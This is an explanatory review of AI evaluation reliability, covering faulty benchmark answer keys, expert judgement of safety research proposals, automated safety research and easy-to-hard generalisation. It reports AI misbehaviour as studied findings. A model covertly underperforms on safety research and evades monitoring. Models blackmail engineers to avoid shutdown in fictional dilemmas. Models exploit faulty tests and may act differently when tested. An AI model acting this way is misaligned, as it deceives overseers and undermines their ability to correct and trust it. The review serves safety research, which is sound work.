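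The problems differ by subject. Of the questions that did not pass the first check, 37% in mathematics and 38% in biology and medicine had wrong answers. In physics, engineering and the humanities, fewer than 30% of these suspect questions had clearly valid answers, and Zhai and colleagues couldn't tell whether most of the other answers were valid. The problem in mathematics therefore looks like wrong answers, while in the humanities it looks more like a lack of agreed answers. Part of this contrast comes from the procedure, though, because Zhai and colleagues set aside questions from subjects in which answers are hard to verify.

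The rise in scores should be read with some caution because AI models were used in the checking. If reviewers looked harder at questions where models disagreed with the key, they would have found more of the errors that lowered models' scores and fewer of the errors that raised them. The rise may then slightly exaggerate how unfair the exam had been.

### Coding tests that reject correct programs

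Coding exams use automatic tests as an answer key. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming tasks, and three software engineers reviewed each one before its release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examined the 138 tasks that the model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers checked each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

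In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a correct program didn't need. For example, one test required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The rate is presumably lower among the other 362 tasks, since a model can regularly solve them.

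Faulty tests can also reward models for remembering the original solution, while penalising programs that follow the instructions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one case, the model's written reasoning referred to the software's published release notes, which named the required detail.

OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 200 tasks (27.4% of the public set) as broken. Engineers working in parallel, five to a task, judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation.

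By then, the best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If about 30% of the tasks were broken, then at least a tenth of all tasks were broken ones that a model still passed. One likely reason is that some tests were too lenient and would accept an incomplete program. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Auditors who check only the tasks that models fail will miss this kind of error.

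### Why the questions that models fail have worse keys

Test makers often make an exam harder by keeping the questions that current models get wrong. But a model is also marked wrong when its answer is right and the key is mistaken. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Other researchers had relabelled its 50,000 test images by hand, and Guo used their work to count how many of the original labels were wrong among the images that different sets of AI classifiers were marked wrong on.

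| Images kept | Share of all images | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11.1% |
| Those that one standard classifier gets wrong | about 25% | 28% |
| Those that all 66 classifiers get wrong | 3.8% | 61% |

If $\pi$ is the share of wrong labels in the whole collection, $c$ the share of wrongly labelled images that survive the selection, and $f$ the share of all images that survive it, then the share of wrong labels among the survivors is

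$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

With all 66 classifiers, $\theta$ is 61%, $\pi$ is 11.1% and $f$ is 3.8%, so $c$, the share of wrongly labelled images that survive, is about 21%. About 1.7% of correctly labelled images survive, so a wrong label is about 12 times as likely to survive as a right one. At least one classifier usually gets a difficult image right, whereas nothing leads good classifiers to agree on a wrong label.

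Faulty questions also seem to make up a larger share of failures on Humanity's Last Exam as models get stronger. If 26% of the exam's questions needed a correction to the wording or answer, as estimated, those questions account for about 30% of the failures of Grok 4.1, the weakest model that Zhai and colleagues list. The share is 33% for GPT-5.2 and 35% for Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest. If a future model answered 90% of the sound questions and 15% of the faulty ones, three-quarters of its failures would be on faulty questions.

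This complicates the evidence that harder tasks have worse labels. If "hard" means that models fail, wrong keys will be more common among hard questions even if experts were equally careful with every question. HealthBench and PRBench also define their "Hard" subsets by model failure, so their criteria could be less reliable than average for this reason alone. To test whether difficulty itself causes errors, researchers would need to sort questions by something that doesn't depend on the key, such as how long specialists need to answer them.

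Models' wrong answers can also help find mistakes in answer keys with little effort. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a statistical method to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Of the questions the method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Land traces some of the errors to benchmark makers copying questions and their wrong answers from older datasets.

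Having people check the images after selection can remove most of the extra label errors. ImageNet-A was also built from images that a classifier got wrong, but people then picked out the clear ones. Guo's annotator found 10% of the labels wrong in a sample of the finished set, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. Such a test remains hard even after its labels are cleaned. A separate group of models scored 22% on ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong, and 44% on the few hundred of those whose labels two independent relabellings support.

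## Can experts judge AI safety research?

People can check a security label by running the program, or a photograph's label by looking again. Much of AI safety research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they don't, has no comparable check. For example, if a study concludes that a new model has no hidden goals, readers must decide whether to believe it before the company releases the model, and may learn only after the release whether they were right.

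The problem grows if AI systems do the research. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) describes this as AI companies' main strategy for alignment. People would still have to choose which AI-written proposals to pursue and which conclusions to trust. A bad choice of proposal wastes a few months, but trusting a wrong conclusion could put a dangerous model into use.

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

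In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well experts agree about proposals. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, such as why a model's defences do well in tests but fail against new attacks in real use. Baig and colleagues added some questions of their own, then narrowed the full set to 45. Opus 4.6 wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and several rounds of filtering reduced these to three per question, leaving 135 proposals of roughly 250 words each.

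Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a typical chatbot idea, a 3 something a research fellow might suggest over lunch, and a 5 an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. Four of them judged the three proposals for each question and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores.

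Baig and colleagues measured agreement by checking whether one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the members of the other pair, leaving out ties. Guessing would produce 50% agreement. Comparing across pairs was a good decision because partners who have just talked may agree for that reason alone.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
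|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone did not raise agreement. Across all judgements, agreement was 53% before discussion and 49% after, both about what guessing would produce. The rise from 53% to 68% that Baig and colleagues emphasise comes from both discussing the proposals and dropping every judgement that wasn't strongly confident. Dropping those judgements without discussion would have raised agreement to 59%.

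The remaining rise, from 59% to 68%, could easily be luck. The difference is only about one standard error, based on 70 comparisons before discussion and 58 after. One researcher supplied 30 of those 58 and agreed with the other pair 62% of the time, hardly more than the 59% for all of that person's solo judgements. The other six researchers who were ever strongly confident after discussion did better, agreeing in about 21 of 28 comparisons. Also in favour of discussion, averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57% agreement, so if the improvement is real, it came from something they said to each other.

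### What the filter leaves out

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one had appeared in 40 of the original 166. This left 92 pairs, and other researchers agreed with an estimated 77% of the labels.

The 77% agreement figure is uncertain. Most of the 92 pairs of proposals compared answers to different questions, and often no researcher in the other discussion pairs had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues therefore compared scores that might come from two different people, which probably lowers the figure a little. Agreement was 83% where another researcher had scored both proposals, but Baig and colleagues could check only 50 pairs this way. However, agreement was about 70% on the 52 pairs that didn't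 involve the four most frequent proposals. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a model that does well on the benchmark may partly have learned that person's preferences.

Is 77% a sign of better judges or of easier questions? Suppose two researchers each pick the better proposal with probability $p$ and make their mistakes independently. They agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

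The initial agreement of 53% then implies that each of them was right about 62% of the time. Even a judge who was always right would agree with such colleagues only 62% of the time, so better judges alone can't explain the 77% figure. The filter must also have selected pairs that were easier to tell apart.

Those easy pairs were rare. After discussion, there were 285 comparisons between proposals for the same question. The researcher had strong confidence in 58 of them, and 18 of those (6% of the total) also had a two-point gap. Agreement in those 18 was 83%. A two-point gap didn't help when the researcher's confidence was weak (52% agreement) or medium (45%).

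Only four of the researchers had judged another 24 questions, and Baig and colleagues left these out too, partly because agreement on them was much lower. This is reasonable for a benchmark, which needs meaningful labels, but a fellowship has to choose among all its proposals, including those its reviewers disagree about.

### Why did they agree so little?

The researchers had 90 minutes for every five questions, or six minutes per proposal, plus four minutes per proposal for discussion. People deciding how to spend four months of two researchers' time would normally take longer. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues secretly entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round for the fellowship, where reviewers had up to 30 minutes. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that an AI had written them.

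The proposals were also rather similar. One model had written them all, and the filtering had removed most of the weaker ones. Nearly three-quarters of the scores were a 2 or a 3. Experts who can't rank three similar proposals might still reliably separate a good proposal from a terrible one.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal. In another 9% somebody didn't know about relevant earlier work, in 6% the text had confused both people, and in 5% it was unclear how well the proposal answered the question. Together these make up 37% of the disagreements, and more time and clearer writing could probably settle many of them.

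Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. These disputes have a right answer, but finding it may require running the proposed experiment. In 21%, the researchers weighted the project's importance, novelty and practicality differently, which more reading or training wouldn't resolve.

A larger dataset has a similar limitation. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 machine-learning proposals from papers submitted to a leading conference and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. With that many labels, many errors from careless reviewing can average out, but a method that reviewers wrongly trust would still score highly.

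### Do AI judges do better?

An AI system that shared experts' judgement could read far more proposals than the experts can. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on the 92 pairs. On average, the models matched 52% of the labels, ranging from 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Claude Fable 5.

This is almost exactly what guessing would produce. If 19 people answered 92 questions by tossing coins, the best of them would typically score about 60% and the worst about 40%. So the ranking is nearly meaningless, which may be why the smaller, older Claude Haiku 4.5 (56%) outscored Claude Opus 5 (51%). The best evidence that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing is that its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and rose similarly when it scored the proposals one at a time.

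Fable 5 was also weak at comparing proposals for the same question. On the 18 pairs of this kind, it matched only 31% of the labels when it could see the question, while the researchers matched 82%. On pairs from different questions, it matched 69%, not far below the researchers' 76%. Models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although the instructions told them not to. When the question was hidden, Fable 5 matched 47% of the labels on the same-question pairs.

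Newer models have not closed the gap. When Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November 2026 for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

Models look much better when their judgments are tested against results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI development. The models had to design experiments and interpret the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best expert attempts with 2.3 times less computing for experiments (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

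*TasteVal* covers AI development in general, not just safety, and its models could learn from each experiment before choosing the next. Still, the contrast suggests that poor judgement by the models may not fully explain their low scores on *TASTE*. If a model had better judgement than the ten researchers, it would disagree with them whenever they were wrong, and the benchmark would count each disagreement as an error. A low score could therefore reflect either poor judgement or better judgement than the researchers', which is awkward for a test meant to show whether AI systems can take over from human judges.

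### How honest AI researchers could mislead everyone

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that automated safety research could convince a company that a dangerous model is safe, even if the AI systems doing the research are not deliberately deceptive.

They argue that before a company releases a new model, it needs the research to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the model is not scheming. A scheming model covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. The estimate has to show low risk and be well calibrated. If each model helps to assess its successor, a mistaken estimate could also put a scheming model in charge of assessing the next one.

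The next premise is that such an estimate depends on judgements that people get systematically wrong. Researchers can measure how a model answers an honesty test, but someone then has to judge how much the result reveals about the model's behaviour when it has real power. Bowkis and colleagues support the premise with examples from the history of science, including belief in the aether. These examples show that experts can share an error for decades, but not how often this happens. *TASTE* doesn't help much here because its researchers disagreed with each other. Disagreement at least warns everyone to be careful, whereas a shared error looks like consensus.

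Bowkis and colleagues then argue that errors will be harder to spot in AI-written research than in human research. Besides optimisation pressure and mistakes no human would make, agents built from the same model will tend to repeat each other's errors. Agents may also produce more papers than people can read carefully, and could eventually rely on concepts that people can't follow. The evidence for optimisation pressure is good because Wen and colleagues measured it, though with non-experts working under short time limits. The concern about concepts people can't follow is more speculative. If it proves right, people couldn't rely on a program to check the research for them. A program was able to check Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but nobody has a formal definition of "safe to release" for a program to check against.

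The last premise, about late feedback, is that safety researchers, unlike physicists, may not get a second chance after an overly optimistic judgement. This premise seems to me the most open to dispute. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or deceive people in obvious ways. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, researchers might find many errors while they still do little harm. Early detection would fail if a model became good at concealment before it did anything noticeably wrong, or if a method worked on every model up to a certain level of ability and then stopped working.

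The argument shows how a company could be confident and wrong, but it doesn't establish how likely that is. It also leaves out deliberate sabotage, which may be too optimistic. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported in November 2026 that the company's model GPT-6 Astra had underperformed on some safety research without saying so, and that OpenAI's monitoring had mostly missed this.

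### Ten studies that share an assumption

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every study behind it is competent. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the risk that it is scheming looks tiny. But they might all rely on the same theory of why AI systems behave as they do, and if that theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong.

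Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is scheming, and that a model which isn't scheming passes every study. All the studies share an assumption that has a 20% chance of being false. If the assumption is true, each study independently has a 30% chance of missing a scheming model. If it is false, every study misses it. The probability that a scheming model passes $n$ studies is then

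$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.3^n$$

The second part shrinks quickly as the number of studies grows, but the 0.2 stays constant. The total for a single study is 0.44, so an analyst who wrongly treated the studies as independent would use $0.44^n$.

| Studies the model has passed | Risk of scheming if treated as independent | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 2.4% |
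| 10 | 0.003% | 2.2% |

After ten studies, the actual risk is about 700 times the analyst's estimate. A hundred more studies of the same kind would leave the actual risk at 2.2%. The same limit applied to a large panel of judges who all make the same mistake.

An eleventh study that doesn't rely on the assumption is much more useful. If it also has a 30% chance of missing a scheming model, and the model passes, the risk falls from 2.2% to about 0.7%, which is less than a third of what it was. The second to tenth studies together only halved it. Testing the assumption itself would help too. A company that can afford only a few more studies should therefore choose different kinds of evidence, even if each new study is a little weaker than another of the old kind.

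In practice, analysts don't have a list of shared assumptions with a probability for each. Some are easy to find, such as when two papers use the same technique to read a model's internal activity. Others may be unknown to everyone, or may start to matter only when a new model gains a new ability. Relying on a few key papers would make the connections easier to trace, but Bowkis and colleagues note that if an AI agent chooses the papers, people have to trust its choice. They suggest borrowing from engineers who build safety cases for other technologies, who sometimes draw networks showing how their evidence is connected. Such a diagram can include only the connections somebody has thought of, but drawing it makes people look for them.

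### Safety research with a score

Some safety research needs far less human judgement. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Each agent, built with Claude Opus 4.8, searched the literature, proposed a training method and used it to train a model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agent then used the benchmark scores to improve its method, while trying to preserve the model's general abilities.

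The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Starting the agents off with the researchers' ideas didn't improve the results.

An agent that pursues a benchmark score might raise the score without improving the behaviour, as happened when models learned to exploit faulty coding tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner checked for this and found that the best methods still worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Bowkis and colleagues, that AI-written safety research would look good but achieve little.

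However, all three checks use tests, so they all rely on models behaving the same way when they aren't being tested. That assumption seems fairly safe for the models in this study but less so for the most capable ones, which often suspect they are being tested. If it is wrong, all three checks could be misleading at once, as in the example of the ten studies.

No source gives a percentage for how much safety work can be scored like this, but there is some agreement about which kinds can. frmsaul's post includes resistance to jailbreaks, training small models to behave better, and games in which an auditor looks for a flaw that someone has planted in a model. It excludes some kinds of defence against attackers and the question of whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner likewise contrast their ten failures with harder problems, such as getting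 a model to reveal what it knows.

Even scored tasks contain judgements that the score doesn't cover. An agent that attacks a model to find its weaknesses has to decide which behaviours to look for and what counts as a success, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that these small decisions affect the larger conclusions. Choosing the benchmark also takes judgement. If agents start to design benchmarks as well, a flaw in a benchmark will spread to all the research that uses it. High scores also don't guarantee good work in general. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks drawn from the work of the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

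The share of tasks with a score also matters less than it sounds, because even if agents did 95% of the work behind a safety assessment on scored tasks, the decision to release the model would still depend on how someone interprets the results. Automation could improve that judgement by freeing researchers' time, as frmsaul hopes, letting them spend hours on a judgement that took six minutes in *TASTE*. But the agents would also give them many more proposals and results to judge.

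## Can training on easy tasks replace labels on hard ones?

When experts can't label hard tasks reliably, a developer could train a model only on labelled easy tasks and hope that it also performs well on the hard ones. Researchers call this transfer easy-to-hard generalisation.

Whether training on easy tasks can replace labels on hard ones depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Physics text includes correct solutions to hard problems as well as students' mistakes, and a model trained to predict it has to be able to continue either. Labels may therefore only need to teach the model to give the correct answer, not the physics itself, and school questions could do that as well as doctoral ones. If the model lacks the skill altogether, easy labels can't bring it out.

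### The first results

Hase and colleagues tested this on school and college science, trivia, and maths word problems. Their main model, Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters, either saw eight or ten solved examples in its prompt or trained on 160. They then measured how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones had provided:

$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

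All three terms are accuracies on hard questions, after the model has been given easy examples, hard examples or none. If the model scores 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples have recovered 80% of the gap between no examples and hard ones. In the experiments, easy examples usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap, whether difficulty was measured by school grade, number of reasoning steps or in several other ways.

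Prompts worked less well when their examples were much easier than the test questions. On college science questions, prompts with 8th-grade examples (for pupils of about 13) recovered 74% of the gap, and prompts with 3rd-grade examples (about 8) recovered 57%. Ten 3rd-grade questions can't teach college physics, so the model must have had much of the skill already. It may also have memorized some answers, because Hase and colleagues couldn't rule out that it had seen the test questions before. They also found that easy examples beat hard ones when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, which is a plausible difference for specialist subjects.

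In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on easy problems and used it to supervise a model on hard ones. They reasoned that checking a solution is usually easier than finding one, so the ability to check might extend to harder problems than the ability to solve. They used competition maths problems graded from level 1 to level 5, with solutions for levels 1 to 3 and only the questions for levels 4 and 5. The reward model scored each step of a solution, and these scores provided the rewards for training a 7-billion-parameter model.

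| Share of problems solved | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| After, best result | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

The overall score slightly beat the previous best of 33.0% for a comparable model trained on all levels. But the test had only 500 problems. The model solved 26 more of them than before, about 23 of which were at levels 1 to 3. On the hard problems, it went from solving about 39 out of 262 to about 42, which could easily be luck.

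The judge did better when it only had to choose among finished attempts. In a programming test, Sun and colleagues trained a judge on introductory problems and had it pick the best of 16 programs written by a 34-billion-parameter model. The chosen programs completely solved 10.7% of interview-level problems, compared with 6.0% for a single attempt, and 3% of competition problems, compared with 1%. In maths, votes weighted by the judge's scores also beat plain majority votes, and by more on the hard problems. Choosing among attempts puts less pressure on a judge than training does, because the model isn't changing in response to the judge's mistakes.

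### Learning from a weaker supervisor

A developer may have labels for the hard tasks that are simply not very good. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by letting a small model play the part of the human. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see what it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure resembles the one above, but it starts from the supervisor's accuracy:

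$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, and the large one is right 84% of the time when trained on correct labels. If the large model reaches 72% when trained on the small model's labels, it has recovered 12 of the 24 points, or 50% of the gap. It would recover none of the gap if it only copied the small model's answers.

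On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, the result ranged from almost nothing with the weakest supervisors to over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. The method did worst on predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, where it recovered roughly 10% of the gap. In the example above, 10% would mean an accuracy of 62.4%. The poor result on this task is discouraging because reward models perform the same task when developers train a chatbot.

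Burns and colleagues suggest that a large student model can outperform its small supervisor because the supervisor's errors are hard to imitate, so the student relies partly on what it had already learned. With more training, the student does pick up the errors. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had gone through the data once. To counter this, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

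In a follow-up, the research group EleutherAI tried several ways to improve the student, and only a version of this confidence term showed possible signs of consistent gains. A theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also attributes the main limits to the weak supervisor and the training objective, and warns against training the student for too long.

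The method may work less well with human supervisors than these results suggest. Language models are trained on enormous amounts of human writing, including human mistakes, so they may imitate a person's errors much more easily than a small model's. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their large models had been trained on plenty of human-level work on these tasks, whereas nobody has written the superhuman answers that a future model would have to produce.

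### When difficulty means what models get wrong

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a much less hopeful conclusion. They ignored human opinions about difficulty and collected the results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks. From these they estimated an ability $\theta$ for each model and a difficulty $\beta$ for each question, using item response theory, the method Land used to find mislabelled questions. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

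$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and one whose ability is 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark's questions by difficulty into ten equal groups, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

Training on questions of one difficulty helped most on questions of similar difficulty, and helped less as the gap grew. On a benchmark of professional and academic questions, a model trained on the easiest group did well on other easy questions, but its results worsened quickly from about the middle of the difficulty range onwards. When the gap was large, training sometimes left models worse than before. Training on the hardest questions didn't reliably help on easy ones either, and sometimes hurt. The pattern was similar for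 seven models with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters.

### Do the studies contradict each other?

The papers conflict less than their titles suggest, partly because they mean different things by "hard". Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty mostly correlated weakly with their own measure, which is based on how hard questions are for models. The best match was answer length in one maths benchmark, with a correlation of 0.56. In the benchmark of professional and academic questions, longer answers went with slightly easier questions (−0.28). The hardest questions for models can therefore include some that are easy for people, such as counting problems.

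Labels are scarce when questions are hard for humans. If a question is hard only for models, a developer can pay people to label it, so poor transfer to such questions is inconvenient but doesn't leave the developer without supervision. Different definitions of difficulty can't fully explain the conflicting results, however, because Hase and colleagues also found good transfer using one measure based on models' performance.

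The two teams also measured success differently. Suppose a model scores 30% on the hardest questions before training, and 31% after training on either easy or hard examples. By Hase and colleagues' measure, easy examples have recovered 100% of the gap. By Kordi and colleagues' measure, they have added one point, which looks like almost no transfer. Both descriptions are accurate, but readers can't convert one measure into the other because Kordi and colleagues leave out the results for training and testing on the same group.

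Training also had less to add in the later study. Hase and colleagues mainly used a model that had only learned to predict text, while Kordi and colleagues used models that developers had already trained to follow instructions and answer questions. Kordi and colleagues then adjusted all the models' parameters on sometimes very small sets of questions (about 117 per group in the school science benchmark). Models tend to fail questions with wrong answer keys, so the hardest groups in the later study probably contain more bad labels than the rest.

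None of this explains the cases where training made models worse. If easy examples only brought out an existing skill, they might not help on hard questions, but they shouldn't make models worse.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an explanation for the damage. They split each of three training sets into thirds by the length of the worked solution, which tracks how often a strong model fails, and trained a small model on each third.

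| Training set | Easiest third | Middle third | Hardest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math (94,000 examples) | 61.1% | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| OpenMath (200,000) | 71.7% | 70.1% | 69.0% |
| OpenScience (200,000) | 53.4% | 53.0% | 41.2% |

The percentages are accuracies on separate maths or science tests. No level of difficulty was best in every case, and the sets differ in too many ways to tell why from the table. When Liu and colleagues varied the amount of data within one set, they found that the best difficulty for training rose as the number of examples grew. In small samples of OpenR1-Math, removing the hardest tenth of the examples helped. In large samples, removing the hardest tenth did harm, while removing the easiest tenth helped.

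The researchers investigated what was going wrong using artificial maths problems, whose difficulty they could set exactly. A model trained on fairly easy problems got better at easy problems and worse at hard ones. It had fitted its training data well, but the hard problems were too different from that data. A model trained on a limited number of very hard problems got worse at everything, because it had too few examples to learn even that kind of problem. More data greatly reduces this second weakness, so training on harder problems becomes worthwhile.

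This fits the earlier results reasonably well. Hase and colleagues used between eight and a few hundred examples, and easy examples should be a good choice when there are so few. A developer who could collect tens of thousands of hard labels would probably get worse results by relying on easy ones. But there are usually too few experts to label that many hard examples. Liu and colleagues' hard problems came with worked solutions, so their experiments don't include the difficulty of finding someone able to write one.

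### Training with no labels at all

If a model already has the skill, it may not need even the easy labels. Unsupervised elicitation is an attempt to draw out a model's existing knowledge without giving it any correct answers. The algorithm in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for a set of labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can predict well from one another. True labels tend to have both properties, so the hope is that the algorithm will find them.

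One experiment shows why this is attractive. Pretrained models are far better than people at a gender-prediction task, for which the human labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate. Prompting the models with those labels failed to bring out their full ability. A second experiment shows the limit. It used pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the algorithm did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems favored mentioning the sun. People have to specify a preference like this, which a model cannot infer from its earlier training. They also have to specify a developer's decision about whether a chatbot must state that it is an AI, on which the psychiatrists disagreed.

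Some other feature of a text may also be more prominent to a model than its truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that use no labels alongside one trained on easy labels. Some methods put examples in the prompt, while others used probes, simple formulas that read a model's internal activity. Adding a remark that a character agreed with a maths solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods. When the methods were used to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

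The second challenge was that in many safety tasks, almost all the available examples are harmless, and nobody knows which ones aren't. Canavan and colleagues tried to separate safe computer commands from malicious ones after training on sets that were 99% or 100% safe. They scored each method by the probability that it would rank a random safe example above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. None of the methods without labels got above 0.75. The probe trained on easy labels reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, although its only labelled examples were statements about which of two numbers is larger. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the same approach scored 0.67.

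For the third challenge, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the maths but not the politics. Every method was about equally confident on both, so a developer couldn't have used a method's confidence to identify the questions with no correct answer.

Combining several methods helped with some of these problems but solved none reliably. Better results may be possible, because the models were fairly old and judged each statement without writing out reasoning, and Canavan and colleagues didn't try retraining them. But earlier tests used balanced sets of answerable questions without distractions, so they now seem like poor guides to real use.

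### From correct answers to good conduct

A model that solves hard physics problems after training on easy ones has shown that it can find the right answer. Safety also depends on what a model does when it can already identify the right action. Blackmail, for example, is easy to judge but can do great harm. For cases like this, developers need good behaviour to carry over to situations that the training didn't cover.

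Anthropic had found that models in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) tried to remove such behaviour from Claude Sonnet 4, using three kinds of scene that tempted the model to commit blackmail, commit sabotage or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
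|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaving well in similar scenes | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with answers that discuss ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, in a larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone helped little, although the scenes closely resembled the tests. Examples that also explained the behaviour worked much better. Training on conversations in which the AI advised a user facing a dilemma was the most efficient, even though the AI did not face the dilemma itself.

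Training on scenes like the tests also reduced misbehaviour in the tests but not in separate automated audits, so the tests became less useful as a warning. The model trained on advice did best in an audit that compared the approaches. Similarly, Anthropic found that its released model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenes like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on such scenes.

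The advice worked only because its quality was high. Claude wrote the answers, then rewrote them to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how it should behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, barely below the starting point. They had also tried selecting training examples with their usual reward model for chat, which worked less well than simply checking that the AI had resisted the temptation. They suspect that this reward model scored conduct in such scenes poorly. So a small number of good labels from an easier setting can replace a large number from the setting of interest, but a person or model still has to be able to identify good answers.

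Good behaviour may be harder to transfer than correct answers because it is compatible with many different motives. A model might refuse to blackmail people because it cares about them, or because it has learned that an email it could use for blackmail is a trap. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical training in good behaviour, but first trained each on documents describing a different set of values. The models then learned different values from the same examples.

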